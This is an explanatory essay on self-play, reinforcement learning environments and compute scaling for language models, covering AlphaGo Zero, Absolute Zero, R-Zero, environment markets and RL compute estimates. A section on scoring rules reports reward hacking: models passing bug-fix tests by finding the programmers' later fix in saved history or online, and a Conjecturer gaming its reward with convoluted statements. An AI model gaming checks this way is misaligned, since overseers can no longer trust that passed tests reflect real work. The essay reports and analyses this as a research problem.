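AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, first studied 30 million moves by expert players, according to Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and knew only the rules. It learned by repeating a loop:

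1. Play: The program plays a game against itself. Before each move, its neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search looks ahead to improve on those suggestions.
2. Score: The rules determine the winner.
3. Update: An algorithm adjusts the network so that its suggestions move closer to what the search chose, and its estimates closer to the actual result.
4. Repeat: The improved network plays the next games.

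The opponent is always exactly as strong as the player, so the games never become too easy or too hard to learn from.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, according to Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete*. That is about 19 games a second, which is possible because many games can run at once. A company with more chips can therefore produce this kind of training material faster. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, which had needed several months of training and far more hardware. In a match between the two, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none.

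DeepMind then generalised the method to other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that the resulting program, AlphaZero, went from random play to a superhuman level within 24 hours. Transformer gives the time for chess as four hours.

### How sudden the advance in Go was

The table shows approximate Elo ratings from a chart by Google DeepMind (2017). A lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. The last column is calculated from the differences in rating.

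| Program | Known for | Approximate rating | Expected score against the program above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | A strong program before AlphaGo | 1,900 | |
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,100 | 99.9% |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,700 | 97% |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat the top-ranked player in 2017 | 4,800 | 99.8% |
| AlphaGo Zero | Used no human games | over 5,000 | over 76% |

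The first AlphaGo made the largest gain, 1,200 points, and it had learned from human games before it played against itself. AlphaGo Zero needed 40 days of training to pass Master, and it led by a little over 200 points. The 100–0 score makes the improvement look larger because it was against an older version.

Whether the first AlphaGo was a discontinuity depends on how fast Go programs had been improving. If they had gained 100 points a year, 1,200 points would equal 12 years of progress, which could pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold even after subtracting the year or two that had elapsed. At 200 points a year, 1,200 points would equal only six years of progress.

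The evidence is mixed. The best rating rose by about 1,900 points in two years, and a single training run went from random play to the top rating in days. But DeepMind had already built three very strong programs that started from human games, so the method that needed no human data did not follow a long stall.

### Why judging has to be easier than producing

In Go, the final score is as accurate for superhuman players as for beginners, so it remained a reliable training signal however strong AlphaGo Zero became. A program that only imitates people might combine the strengths of many players, but its training doesn't reward a good move that no person would make.

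Proof checkers and software tests can score a language model's work in mathematics and programming, much as the rules of a board game determine who won. In other fields, developers often have to rely on a model to grade the answers, and training can then amplify that model's mistakes.

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The developer has no answer key, so it samples many answers from the model and rewards the most common one. If each round of training multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.5, the model gives the wrong answer 92% of the time after five rounds. With a reliable checker, the same training would have raised the right answer from 40% to 84%.

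Voting does help when a model is right more often than not. A model that starts out right 60% of the time reaches 92% in the same five rounds. Test scores can therefore rise quickly at first while the training makes some errors permanent. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) cites an extreme case from work by Kumar and colleagues, in which models rewarded for agreeing with themselves learned to ignore the question and always give the same answer.

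### Language models that set their own problems

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one model both write programming puzzles and solve them. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and an output, with one of them missing. The model has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. The system runs each proposed program in Python and discards any that crash, use forbidden packages or give different results on two runs. It then uses Python to check the solutions.

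When it sets puzzles, the model gets a higher reward for those it seldom solves, but none for those it always or never solves. Zhao and colleagues supplied a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. But "zero data" describes only this stage of training, because the models they used, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, had already been pretrained on human text.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in code raised its average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its final score was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained by RL on problems that people had selected. Larger models gained more. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 5.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter model gained 13.2. On puzzles like those in training, the smallest model levelled off, while the other two were still improving after 200 training steps.

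The gain is less striking when compared with other models' results. Most of it was in mathematics, where the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 23.9 to 39.1. Alibaba's general-purpose version of the same size, tuned to follow instructions, already scored 37.0, and one model trained on human-selected mathematics problems reached 45.8. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on puzzles it set itself raised its overall average by 3.2 points, while training it on human-selected mathematics problems raised the average by 4.5.

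*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removed the outside checker. It used two copies of a Qwen3 base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The Solver's most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the Solver's answers match that one, and the Solver trains only on questions where three to seven of the ten match. The table shows average mathematics scores after each round.

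| Parameters | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. Larger models kept their gains longer, but all three eventually got worse. One likely reason is that the questions became harder and the votes less reliable. Huang and colleagues checked the labels against answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that the share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

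Over such short training, voting was no worse than running code. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 53.7 in mathematics with R-Zero, which uses voting, and 52.7 with Absolute Zero, which runs code. Training on self-set questions first also improved the results of training on human-labelled problems. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 49.0 after training on the human-labelled problems alone and 51.3 when it went through R-Zero first.

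A newer system, described in *Learning What to Practice* (2026), has delayed the decline but not prevented it. The system records why the solver makes mistakes and uses this to choose new questions. Its average mathematics score rose for five rounds to 72.3%, then fell to 71.4% by the seventh. A version that chose questions freely peaked at 69.5% in the third round, and the accuracy of its voted answers fell from 83% to 65% by the fifth. Using the record of mistakes raised that accuracy to 72% on the same fifth-round questions.

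Developers could also replace the vote with a judge model, which *J-Zero* (2026) trains alongside the challenger and solver. Such a judge can make different mistakes from a vote, but its errors still feed back into training unless something outside the system corrects them.

### Why self-made problems stop being useful

Even a perfect checker can only tell whether a solution is right. It can't tell whether the problem was worth solving.

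*Survive or Collapse* (2026) tests self-play with two models: a proposer that writes short Python programs and a solver that predicts what they print. Removing the filter that decides which proposals enter training caused a permanent collapse under every reward scheme. The same collapse occurred with a tiny artificial language of 15 operations, so quirks of Python did not cause it. Giving the proposer access to true answers sped up the collapse if the solver's reward still came only from its own outputs. A survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), concludes that collapse normally follows when either the filter or the link to real answers fails.

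Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran the longest test, described in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They started with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model already trained to write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. They aimed to prove as many as possible of 3,323 theorems, from school to undergraduate level. For each unproved theorem, a Conjecturer wrote a simpler related one. A Solver attempted both, eight times each, and Lean checked the proofs.

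When the Conjecturer's reward depended only on how often the Solver succeeded, it learned to write convoluted statements. Over 80% of them ended in lists of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original theorems, and their conclusions were nearly ten times as long. The Solver had more problems to learn from but proved fewer of the original theorems than it did with better problems.

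Bailey and colleagues added a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scores each new problem for clarity and relevance to the unproved theorem. The Conjecturer's reward is this score multiplied by the reward for difficulty. With the Guide, self-play continued to improve for 200 rounds and passed the estimated limit of their best ordinary RL method in fewer than 80.

The 7-billion-parameter model eventually proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. This comparison overstates the benefit of self-play, because the small model had by then generated 6.3 million proof attempts, about 1,900 for every theorem on the list, and had trained on the successful ones.

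The fitted curve levels off at about 67% of the theorems proved, so more chips would bring the model to that limit sooner but might not raise it. Without the Guide, the estimated limit was 65.5%. The difference is only slightly larger than the 1.1% uncertainty Bailey and colleagues give for their estimates.

AlphaProof, the DeepMind system that helped reach silver-medal standard on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, also uses RL on formal problems. When it faces a hard theorem, a Gemini model writes related problems for it to train on, but the Gemini model does not learn as this happens. Bailey and colleagues tried the same arrangement with their own model, using a fixed Conjecturer. This beat ordinary RL but did worse than using a Conjecturer that kept learning, because the Solver soon mastered the kinds of problem that the fixed Conjecturer could write.

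Software repair suits self-play for similar reasons. One copy of a model can put a bug into a working program, another can try to fix it, and the program's tests show whether the repair worked. Existing tests are more reliable than tests the model writes itself, since a wrong test would reward a wrong repair. Bailey and colleagues mention Choi and colleagues' code-repair system, which bases its generated problems on real data.

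These experiments give some support to the idea that self-play can fail until someone finds the right combination. Under CISPO, a common RL method, the Solver's answers became so uniform that it solved most problems either every time or never. That left the Conjecturer with almost nothing to learn from, and self-play added essentially nothing to ordinary RL. Under a different method, self-play worked for 200 rounds. But the versions with no Guide or a fixed Conjecturer also beat ordinary RL, so self-play was useful even in weaker forms.

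### Sharpening or new ability

The argument for a decades-long stall depends partly on the claim that RL mostly brings out abilities a model already has from pretraining. Researchers call this sharpening.

Researchers test this by letting the model attempt each problem many times, both before and after training. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 1% of the time. After training, it solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 10.5% to 40%. But with a hundred attempts at each problem, the base model would solve both at least once about 63% of the time, while the trained model would still never solve the second.

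Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, ran this test on the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models from Absolute Zero. The trained models did better than the base models when given few attempts, but the base models did better when given many. The base models' advantage was not statistically significant, so the test provides little evidence that self-play destroyed any ability. It also doesn't show that self-play created a new one. The trained models' answers became less varied during training, which leaves fewer unusual solutions to discover.

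Chae and colleagues argue that because RL learns only from successful attempts, self-play can't teach a model a solution that the base model has zero probability of producing.

That limit matters less than it seems, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text. A program that plays Go at random also has some chance of playing a perfect game, yet nobody would say that AlphaGo Zero had merely sharpened its random play. The important question is whether training can make a practically impossible solution likely. A model that gets each step right half the time almost never completes the 20-step job. If practice on shorter jobs raises its success rate to 90% per step, it completes the whole job 12% of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now complete a job that it could not have completed before in any realistic number of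 attempts.

The theorem-proving results fit this account. Self-play proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary RL never proved. It made about twice as many attempts, 8 million against 4 million, which may explain some of the difference. But self-play had a higher estimated limit than ordinary RL and did better than repeated sampling without further training, so working up through easier problems probably matters.

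Self-play could still run out of useful material. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), once a model has learned what it can from its own data, further training behaves like self-distillation, in which the model learns to copy its own output. A model that plateaus would then need better problems or new information, and more computing power would not help.

### Whether the gains carry over to other fields

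Zhao and colleagues found that practice on programming puzzles the models set themselves raised mathematics scores by 10.9 points for the general 7-billion-parameter model and 15.2 for the code model. Models trained by reinforcement learning on programming problems selected by people gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average. This is strong transfer from programming to mathematics, but a computer can check answers in both subjects.

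R-Zero's mathematics questions also improved results on three broader reasoning tests, including one that covers 285 graduate subjects. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average rose from 26.3 to 31.2. Human-labelled mathematics problems helped about as much, so the benefit seems to come from practising reasoning rather than from self-play itself.

Some of that benefit probably comes from using existing knowledge better. One 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional knowledge, rose from 20% to 41% after training with R-Zero. The model did equally well when an untrained Challenger wrote the questions. A model is unlikely to learn that much law or biology from brief training on mathematics, but it can learn to reason before answering or to give answers in the expected form.

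All these tests have known answers, so they don't show whether a model has become better at running a company or choosing a research project. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply to creative writing and dialogue, where no answer is clearly correct. The survey reports that when language models simply talk to each other for a long time, their conversations drift towards the same few patterns whatever the original topic.

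Researchers have extended self-play beyond mathematics and code in areas where they could connect it to outside information. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), one model writes questions and another searches for the answers, with the search results providing the outside information. *RemoteZero* (2026) applies self-training to geospatial reasoning without human labels. Its test accuracy rose from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth, but the last round added only half a percentage point.

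Bailey and colleagues are more hopeful about fields without a perfect checker. People learn from problems they set themselves even though they sometimes misjudge their own answers, and models that check ordinary written mathematics have improved quickly. An imperfect judge may therefore be enough, although the falling accuracy of R-Zero's labels shows that a judge good enough for the first round may not be good enough for the third.

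The method also relies on Lean, which a developer would have to replace in another field. The Conjecturer writes only a statement, and Lean can check any proof of it. To train a robot the same way, the Conjecturer would also have to provide a simulated world and a scoring rule, and mistakes in either could teach the robot the wrong thing.

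## Whether training environments can be scaled up

AI companies already buy and build many reinforcement learning environments. If they could make many more good ones quickly, a shortage of human text would not leave their chips idle.

### One environment and one update

A typical environment is a copy of a software project with a bug in it. The developer freezes the project at a point where some tests fail, then gives the model tools to read files, edit them and run commands. The task is to fix the bug. When the model finishes, a grader runs the tests and awards 1 point if they pass and 0 if they don't. Barber and Denain, who consulted 18 people at AI laboratories and environment companies for Epoch AI's newsletter, also describe imitations of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal. An imitation of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains just one.

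GRPO, a common RL method, compares attempts at the same task. Suppose the model tries the repair 16 times and succeeds four times. The average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. The algorithm makes every token the model wrote in a successful attempt slightly more likely and every token in a failed attempt slightly less likely, in proportion to those differences. It also limits how much any one update can change the model. The algorithm doesn't identify which step fixed the bug, so a pointless command in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the crucial edit, and it takes many attempts to distinguish the two.

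If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Several of the people Barber and Denain consulted therefore want tasks that the model solves at least 2 or 3% of the time. At 2%, 16 attempts have a 28% chance of including a success, and 64 attempts have a 73% chance. Once the model solves a task about 70% of the time, a developer might discard it for a harder one. Tasks become too easy as models improve, so a developer needs a continuing supply of new ones.

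### More attempts at the same tasks

A developer with spare chips can add environments, let the model attempt each task more times, or set longer tasks. More attempts are the easiest to arrange because nobody has to build anything.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured how far this can go. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a fixed set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, which it attempted repeatedly. They held back 1,000 of the problems to test it, and its success rate on those followed an S-shaped curve:

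R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the compute used for RL, and A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B at 2, close to the value in one set of the paper's fits, the model makes 1% of the possible gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid, so any further compute can add only the last 1%.

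The study's largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. A company could therefore predict when the gains would end long before reaching that point.

Better methods can raise the ceiling even when the set of training problems stays the same. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Longer answers, larger batches and larger models also raised it. A version of Meta's Llama 4 outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth of its RL compute. So part of a release from the text shortage could come from better engineering, although Khatri and colleagues got their results by combining known techniques rather than inventing one.

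### How much RL compute a large gain takes

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that improving a language model through RL takes a great deal of compute. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. When the model used 100 times as much compute to answer each question, its score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much compute for RL, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times as much RL compute.

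Ord then compares RL with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much compute. Earlier researchers had estimated that a hundredfold increase in pretraining improves a model about as much as a thousandfold increase in thinking. RL needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking for the same gain, so a gain the size of one GPT generation would take about a million times as much RL compute.

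At first, companies could still scale up RL without adding much to their total training compute, because RL used so little of it. If a company increases its RL compute from 1% to 10% of its pretraining compute, its total rises by only about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5.

On Ord's figures, RL would make poor use of a stock of idle chips, because a GPT-sized gain requires a million times as much RL compute. If a company's capacity had grown 64-fold in three years, scaling up RL by the same factor would bring about 0.3 of a generation. The same increase in pretraining would bring 0.9 if there were enough text. If RL had previously used only a tenth of the company's capacity, the company could expand it 640-fold, but even that would bring slightly less than half a generation.

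Ord's explanation is that RL gives a model very little information for the computation it takes. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he calculates that a token of text can teach a model at most 16 bits early in pretraining and only a few bits later. A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit for a whole attempt, which may be 100,000 tokens long. The longer the task, the less information the model gets per token. However, one bit about whether a plan worked may be more useful than many bits about which word comes next.

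Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord read his slopes from only a few points. Better methods and more varied environments have also probably made RL more efficient since o1. The reply cites Khatri and colleagues' comparison, in which their best recipe improved more than twice as fast as GRPO with each increase in compute, though at a much smaller scale than OpenAI's runs. If Ord's slope were doubled, a GPT-sized gain would take a thousand times as much RL compute instead of a million, and the company with 64 times its earlier capacity would get 0.6 of a generation.

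### Why variety matters more than repetition

Epoch AI's point about environments has some experimental support. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and separately varied the number of environments, tasks and attempts per task. Adding environments helped most and adding attempts helped least in all 21 combinations of model, method and field they tested.

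The table gives their results for an 8-billion-parameter model doing mathematics with a programming tool, and their tests of generated data. The second column is calculated from their fitted curves. Avoidable loss is the part of the model's error that more of that input could eventually remove.

| What the developer adds | Avoidable loss removed by doubling it | Value of a generated item, compared with a real one | Cost of a generated item |
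|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 25% | 0.71 | $4.10 |
| Tasks | 16% | 0.54 | $0.18 |
| Attempts | 7% | 0.34 | $0.02 |

Some kinds of variety in training environments help more than others. In one test, He and colleagues kept the number of software environments at 64 and the amount of training constant. The model later solved 18% of tasks in unfamiliar repositories when the environments were 64 variants of one repository, and 26% when they were eight variants of each of eight repositories. Changing only the starting data inside an environment hardly helped, and neither did adding tasks when there were few environments.

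A company that used all its extra chips for more attempts would therefore waste some of them, but not most. In a test on a 14-billion-parameter model, a balanced budget led to a 51.3% success rate, against 42.9% when nearly all the compute went into attempts. He et al. estimate that the balanced budget could have matched the lower score with about 60% of the compute. The gap was only about one point in the smallest runs, so it might become much wider at the frontier. Training GPT-4 took more than 100,000 times as much compute as their largest budget.

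He and colleagues' rule for how each input should grow with the budget is less reliable than these measurements. Under the rule, environments grow fastest and attempts slowest, but under the cost formula they use, the input with the flattest returns should grow fastest.

Adding environments also brings diminishing returns. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that a model's average score on four sets of tool-use tasks rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978. The largest gains came before the number of environments reached 500.

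### What developers use and what they pay

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open models, generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 tasks for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), and all training after pretraining used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. Khatri and colleagues put RL compute for an earlier DeepSeek model, R1-Zero, at 3.75% of pretraining compute. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) from Xiaomi, another Chinese developer of open models, describes RL in about 120,000 coding environments, which also improved the model's mathematics and general reasoning. The two counts of environments are hard to compare, because a coding environment may hold a single task, while DeepSeek's environments averaged about 47 tasks each.

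Leading American AI companies buy many of their environments. More than 35 companies sell them, according to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries. An imitation website costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like Slack. Individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

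The compute used to train a model on a task can cost more than the task itself. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) expected each attempt at a task to reach about 500,000 tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts would cost $480, and using the task in five training runs would bring the total to $2,400. They concluded that companies should pay a few thousand dollars for a good task rather than waste compute on a poor one. All three run Mechanize, which sells such tasks.

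At their figure, a company needs about 420,000 tasks to use $1 billion of compute, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek generated. Buying them at the prices Barber and Denain heard would cost between $80 million and $830 million. OpenAI is projected to spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026, so using even a modest part of that this way would take millions of tasks.

But Erdil and colleagues price compute at what customers would pay for it. Using idle chips costs less, so a low-quality task that doesn't justify $2,400 of compute at that price might still be worth running on idle chips, as long as it doesn't teach the model something wrong.

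### How models build environments

*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Apple that makes environments with almost no human help. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro invents an app, such as a shop, and writes its database format and the functions that an AI agent can call. It then writes a task, a program that checks whether the agent has completed the task, a database of products and customers, and finally a solution. The system keeps the task only if the checker rejects the untouched database and accepts it after the solution has run.

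Apple's researchers generated 458,752 tasks this way, but only 64 apps, in eight categories that people had chosen. They trained 849 models on different selections of the tasks. As the training set grew, adding new tools and new databases became more useful than adding more tasks for the same tools, which fits the results of He and colleagues. RL in every setting would have cost too much, so the researchers trained the models to imitate successful attempts by GLM-5.2, a stronger model. The experiment therefore can't show how much a leading model, with no stronger one to imitate, would gain from practising in these environments.

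*EnvFactory* (2026) reports that building an environment takes about three minutes of GPU time and succeeds 93% of the time. At that rate, a thousand chips could produce over 400,000 working environments a day. Imitating real phone or computer apps seems to be harder. *GUI-GENESIS* (2026) produced only 27% of environments on the first try and another 22% on the second. But a working imitation responds about ten times as fast as the real app, and each training pass through 1,000 of them saves more than $28,000 in device and grading costs.

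Models can also make old tasks harder, which keeps the tasks useful for longer. *Recursive Environment Scaling for General Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a system that does this by adding requirements that depend on one another. On one set of tasks, the success rate of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 fell from 87% to 29%, which would move a typical task from too easy to useful. The rate could also have fallen because the system made some tasks unfair, but three other models improved when they learned from attempts at the harder versions.

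These methods do not remove the need for real material. When He and colleagues increased the share of generated environments, results eventually fell 5% below those from real environments alone, at about nine generated environments for each real one. For generated tasks, the limit was about three to one. They attribute the difference to checking, because every action in a generated environment has to run as working code, whereas a program may be able to score a generated task that no user would want.

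### Scoring rules that models exploit

The people Barber and Denain consulted consistently ranked resistance to cheating as the most important quality of a good environment. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. For example, a model told to fix a bug might search online for the answer, or find the programmers' later fix in the project's saved history. The tests pass, so the grader gives the model full marks.

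RL then strengthens the cheating. If one attempt in 16 finds the saved repair and the others fail, that attempt scores 0.94 above average, and the update makes the model more likely to look up the answer.

More chips make this problem worse because they allow more attempts. If a model finds a particular flaw in an environment once in 10,000 attempts on average, it will almost certainly not find it in 16 attempts, but it has a 63% chance of finding it in 10,000. An environment that works in a small experiment can therefore fail in a large training run. One founder told Barber and Denain that fixing such flaws takes "many many iterations".

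Automatic checks catch only some of these faults. The Apple system discards a checker that accepts everything or rejects the correct solution, but it might keep one that also accepts a shortcut. A program can also pass every test and still be badly designed. But language models can help with repairs. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) began with 500 generated web environments, used language models to check and repair them, and found that agents trained in the repaired versions did better elsewhere than agents trained in the originals. These agents were small enough to train on a single chip in about three hours, so they were probably much less able to exploit flaws in the scoring rules than a frontier model would be.

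### Where experts are still needed

Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies. He told Transformer that the work depends heavily on human expertise. His company trains models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Writing realistic attacks takes specialists, and there are few to hire. "If you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop," he said.

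One founder quoted by Barber and Denain disagreed about the cause, saying that in their experience the hard part is managing experts and checking their work, not finding them. For instance, contractors may secretly use language models to write the tasks. If so, a company could speed up production with better management, although it would still have to train supervisors and set up quality control. McIntyre's account is more plausible in fields where few people have the skill.

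The evidence from automatic generation doesn't refute either of them. Apple's system can write a shopping app because Gemini has already learned how shops work and the final state of a database shows whether an order went through. A model that hasn't learned how expert attackers think can't write a good test of defenses against them, and a program can't check a legal strategy or a research plan the way it checks an order. Models can quickly produce more practice tasks for work they have learned, but people still have to supply much of the material for other work.

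### How fast environments could absorb idle chips

A company could probably start using a large stock of chips to train on software tasks within months. According to *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, GitHub and similar sites hold 28 million public projects, and programmers add 500 million accepted changes a year. If developers could turn 1% of a year's changes into tasks, they would have 5 million tasks, which would use $12 billion of compute at $2,400 each. Many projects lack good tests, but models can write some of the missing ones and set up the environments.

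The resulting improvement would probably be much smaller than the increase in compute. Even if RL were twice as efficient as Ord estimated, a 64-fold expansion would bring just over half a GPT generation of improvement. Companies already train heavily on software, and in law, business and most sciences, they could make good use of more chips only as fast as people made good tasks and scoring rules.

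A sudden jump would be more likely if someone found a way to automatically write trustworthy scoring rules for work that tests can't check. Companies could then generate environments in many fields at once, and they would already have the chips to use them. None of the systems described here does this. They have extended a method that already worked for code and databases, and each version has been useful before the next one arrived.

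Long tasks would slow even that kind of breakthrough. *EdgeBench* (2026) gives AI agents at least 12 hours for each of its 134 real-world tasks. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues took about 7,400 updates. If every attempt took 12 hours and each round of attempts had to wait for the previous update, that many updates would take ten years. Their method lets training run up to eight updates ahead of the attempts, which would shorten the run to about 15 months. Larger batches might reduce the number of updates, but extra chips could not shorten a 12-hour attempt if most of it was spent waiting for programs or experiments to run.

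## What happened to computing power and progress from 2024 to 2026

The years from 2024 to 2026 are the nearest thing to a real test of the scenario. AI companies reportedly found that larger pretraining runs improved their models less than they had hoped. At about the same time, they began expanding reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and they kept adding chips throughout.

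### The reports of a slowdown

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had disappointed some employees who used or tested it. That May, Altman had told staff that he expected Orion to be significantly better than the previous flagship. It was better, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and one employee thought Orion might not beat older models at programming. OpenAI employees and other researchers blamed a shortage of high-quality text. They also thought that filling the gap with model-written text made new models too similar to old ones.

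Reuters reported delays and disappointing results at major laboratories that were trying to outdo GPT-4. A month before his lecture on the end of pretraining, Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He had left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, which had much less money than its rivals, so he stood to gain if people believed that scale mattered less than new ideas.

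OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and its test results don't suggest that progress had stopped. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. GPT-4.5 has an ECI score of 137.2 and the original GPT-4 has 125.8, a gain of 5.8 points a year. Progress in the first 15 months after GPT-4 had been no faster. GPT-4.5 also beat the best earlier model of its kind, Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, by nearly two points. It looked poor mainly because a different kind of model had already scored 142.3.

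### How fast reinforcement learning grew

That model was o1, which OpenAI had trained with RL to work through a problem in writing before answering. People now call such systems reasoning models. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, two months before the reports of a slowdown, and the full version in December. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which had benchmark scores similar to o1's, and published its method. OpenAI released o3 in April.

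Before these models, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for everything afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). RL compute then grew quickly. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, and a chart it showed when presenting o3 put the model's training compute at ten times o1's. Epoch AI interprets the chart as showing only RL compute. The earliest version of o1 on the chart used a ten-thousandth as much compute as o3 and could still solve about a quarter of a hard mathematics competition, which would be implausible if the chart included pretraining.

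OpenAI did not publish absolute amounts, so the best clue is R1. Epoch AI estimates that R1's RL stage generated about 2 trillion tokens, cost about $1 million and took 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 20% of the compute DeepSeek had used to pretrain the underlying model. Khatri and colleagues' figure for the related R1-Zero was only 3.75%, so these estimates could be wrong by a large factor. NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra reached scores similar to R1's using less than 1% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but NVIDIA had first trained it on R1's worked answers.

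Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on reinforcement learning (RL), and that raising that spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He called this a "crossover point" because companies could expand RL quickly until it cost as much as pretraining.

The largest training runs at the time used over 10^26 FLOP. If RL compute started at R1's level and grew tenfold every three to five months, it would reach that size in 7 to 11 months. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. Epoch AI therefore expected the fast growth to end by about 2026 and thought progress in reasoning models might slow down with it.

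Epoch AI estimated the method's benefit by fitting a curve that relates pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's GPT models. According to the curve, GPT-4o, probably the model o1 started from, would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on a test of PhD-level science questions. Estimates for Anthropic's models ranged from no gain to the equivalent of a hundredfold increase in compute, with a central value of about tenfold. At fourfold growth a year, companies would have needed about 20 months to increase pretraining compute tenfold, whereas RL had probably added less than 20% to the cost of training.

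In the Claude models, better training and longer answers contributed about equally to this gain, each worth roughly a threefold increase in compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 10 to 20 times as many tokens when it reasons at length, and these take more computing power to produce, so the new method created demand for chips from customers as well as from researchers.

### Where the chips went

OpenAI's spending shows how little of a company's compute goes into training the models it releases. Epoch AI estimates, from figures OpenAI showed investors, that the company spent $1.8 billion in 2024 on running models for customers and about $5 billion on compute for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models made up 9.6% of that $5 billion. The rest paid for experiments,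 synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026. Final training runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million.

Companies find new methods by running experiments, so the chips they use for experiments aren't idle in the sense that matters for the scenario. But these chips are a reserve that a company can move to final training runs whenever a method seems worth giving up experiments for. If OpenAI had stopped all other research in 2024, it could have made its final training runs about ten times larger without renting another chip. A text shortage does not create this reserve. Chips used for experiments also do no work some of the time, because they spend more time than chips in final training runs waiting between runs and recovering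 from failed jobs.

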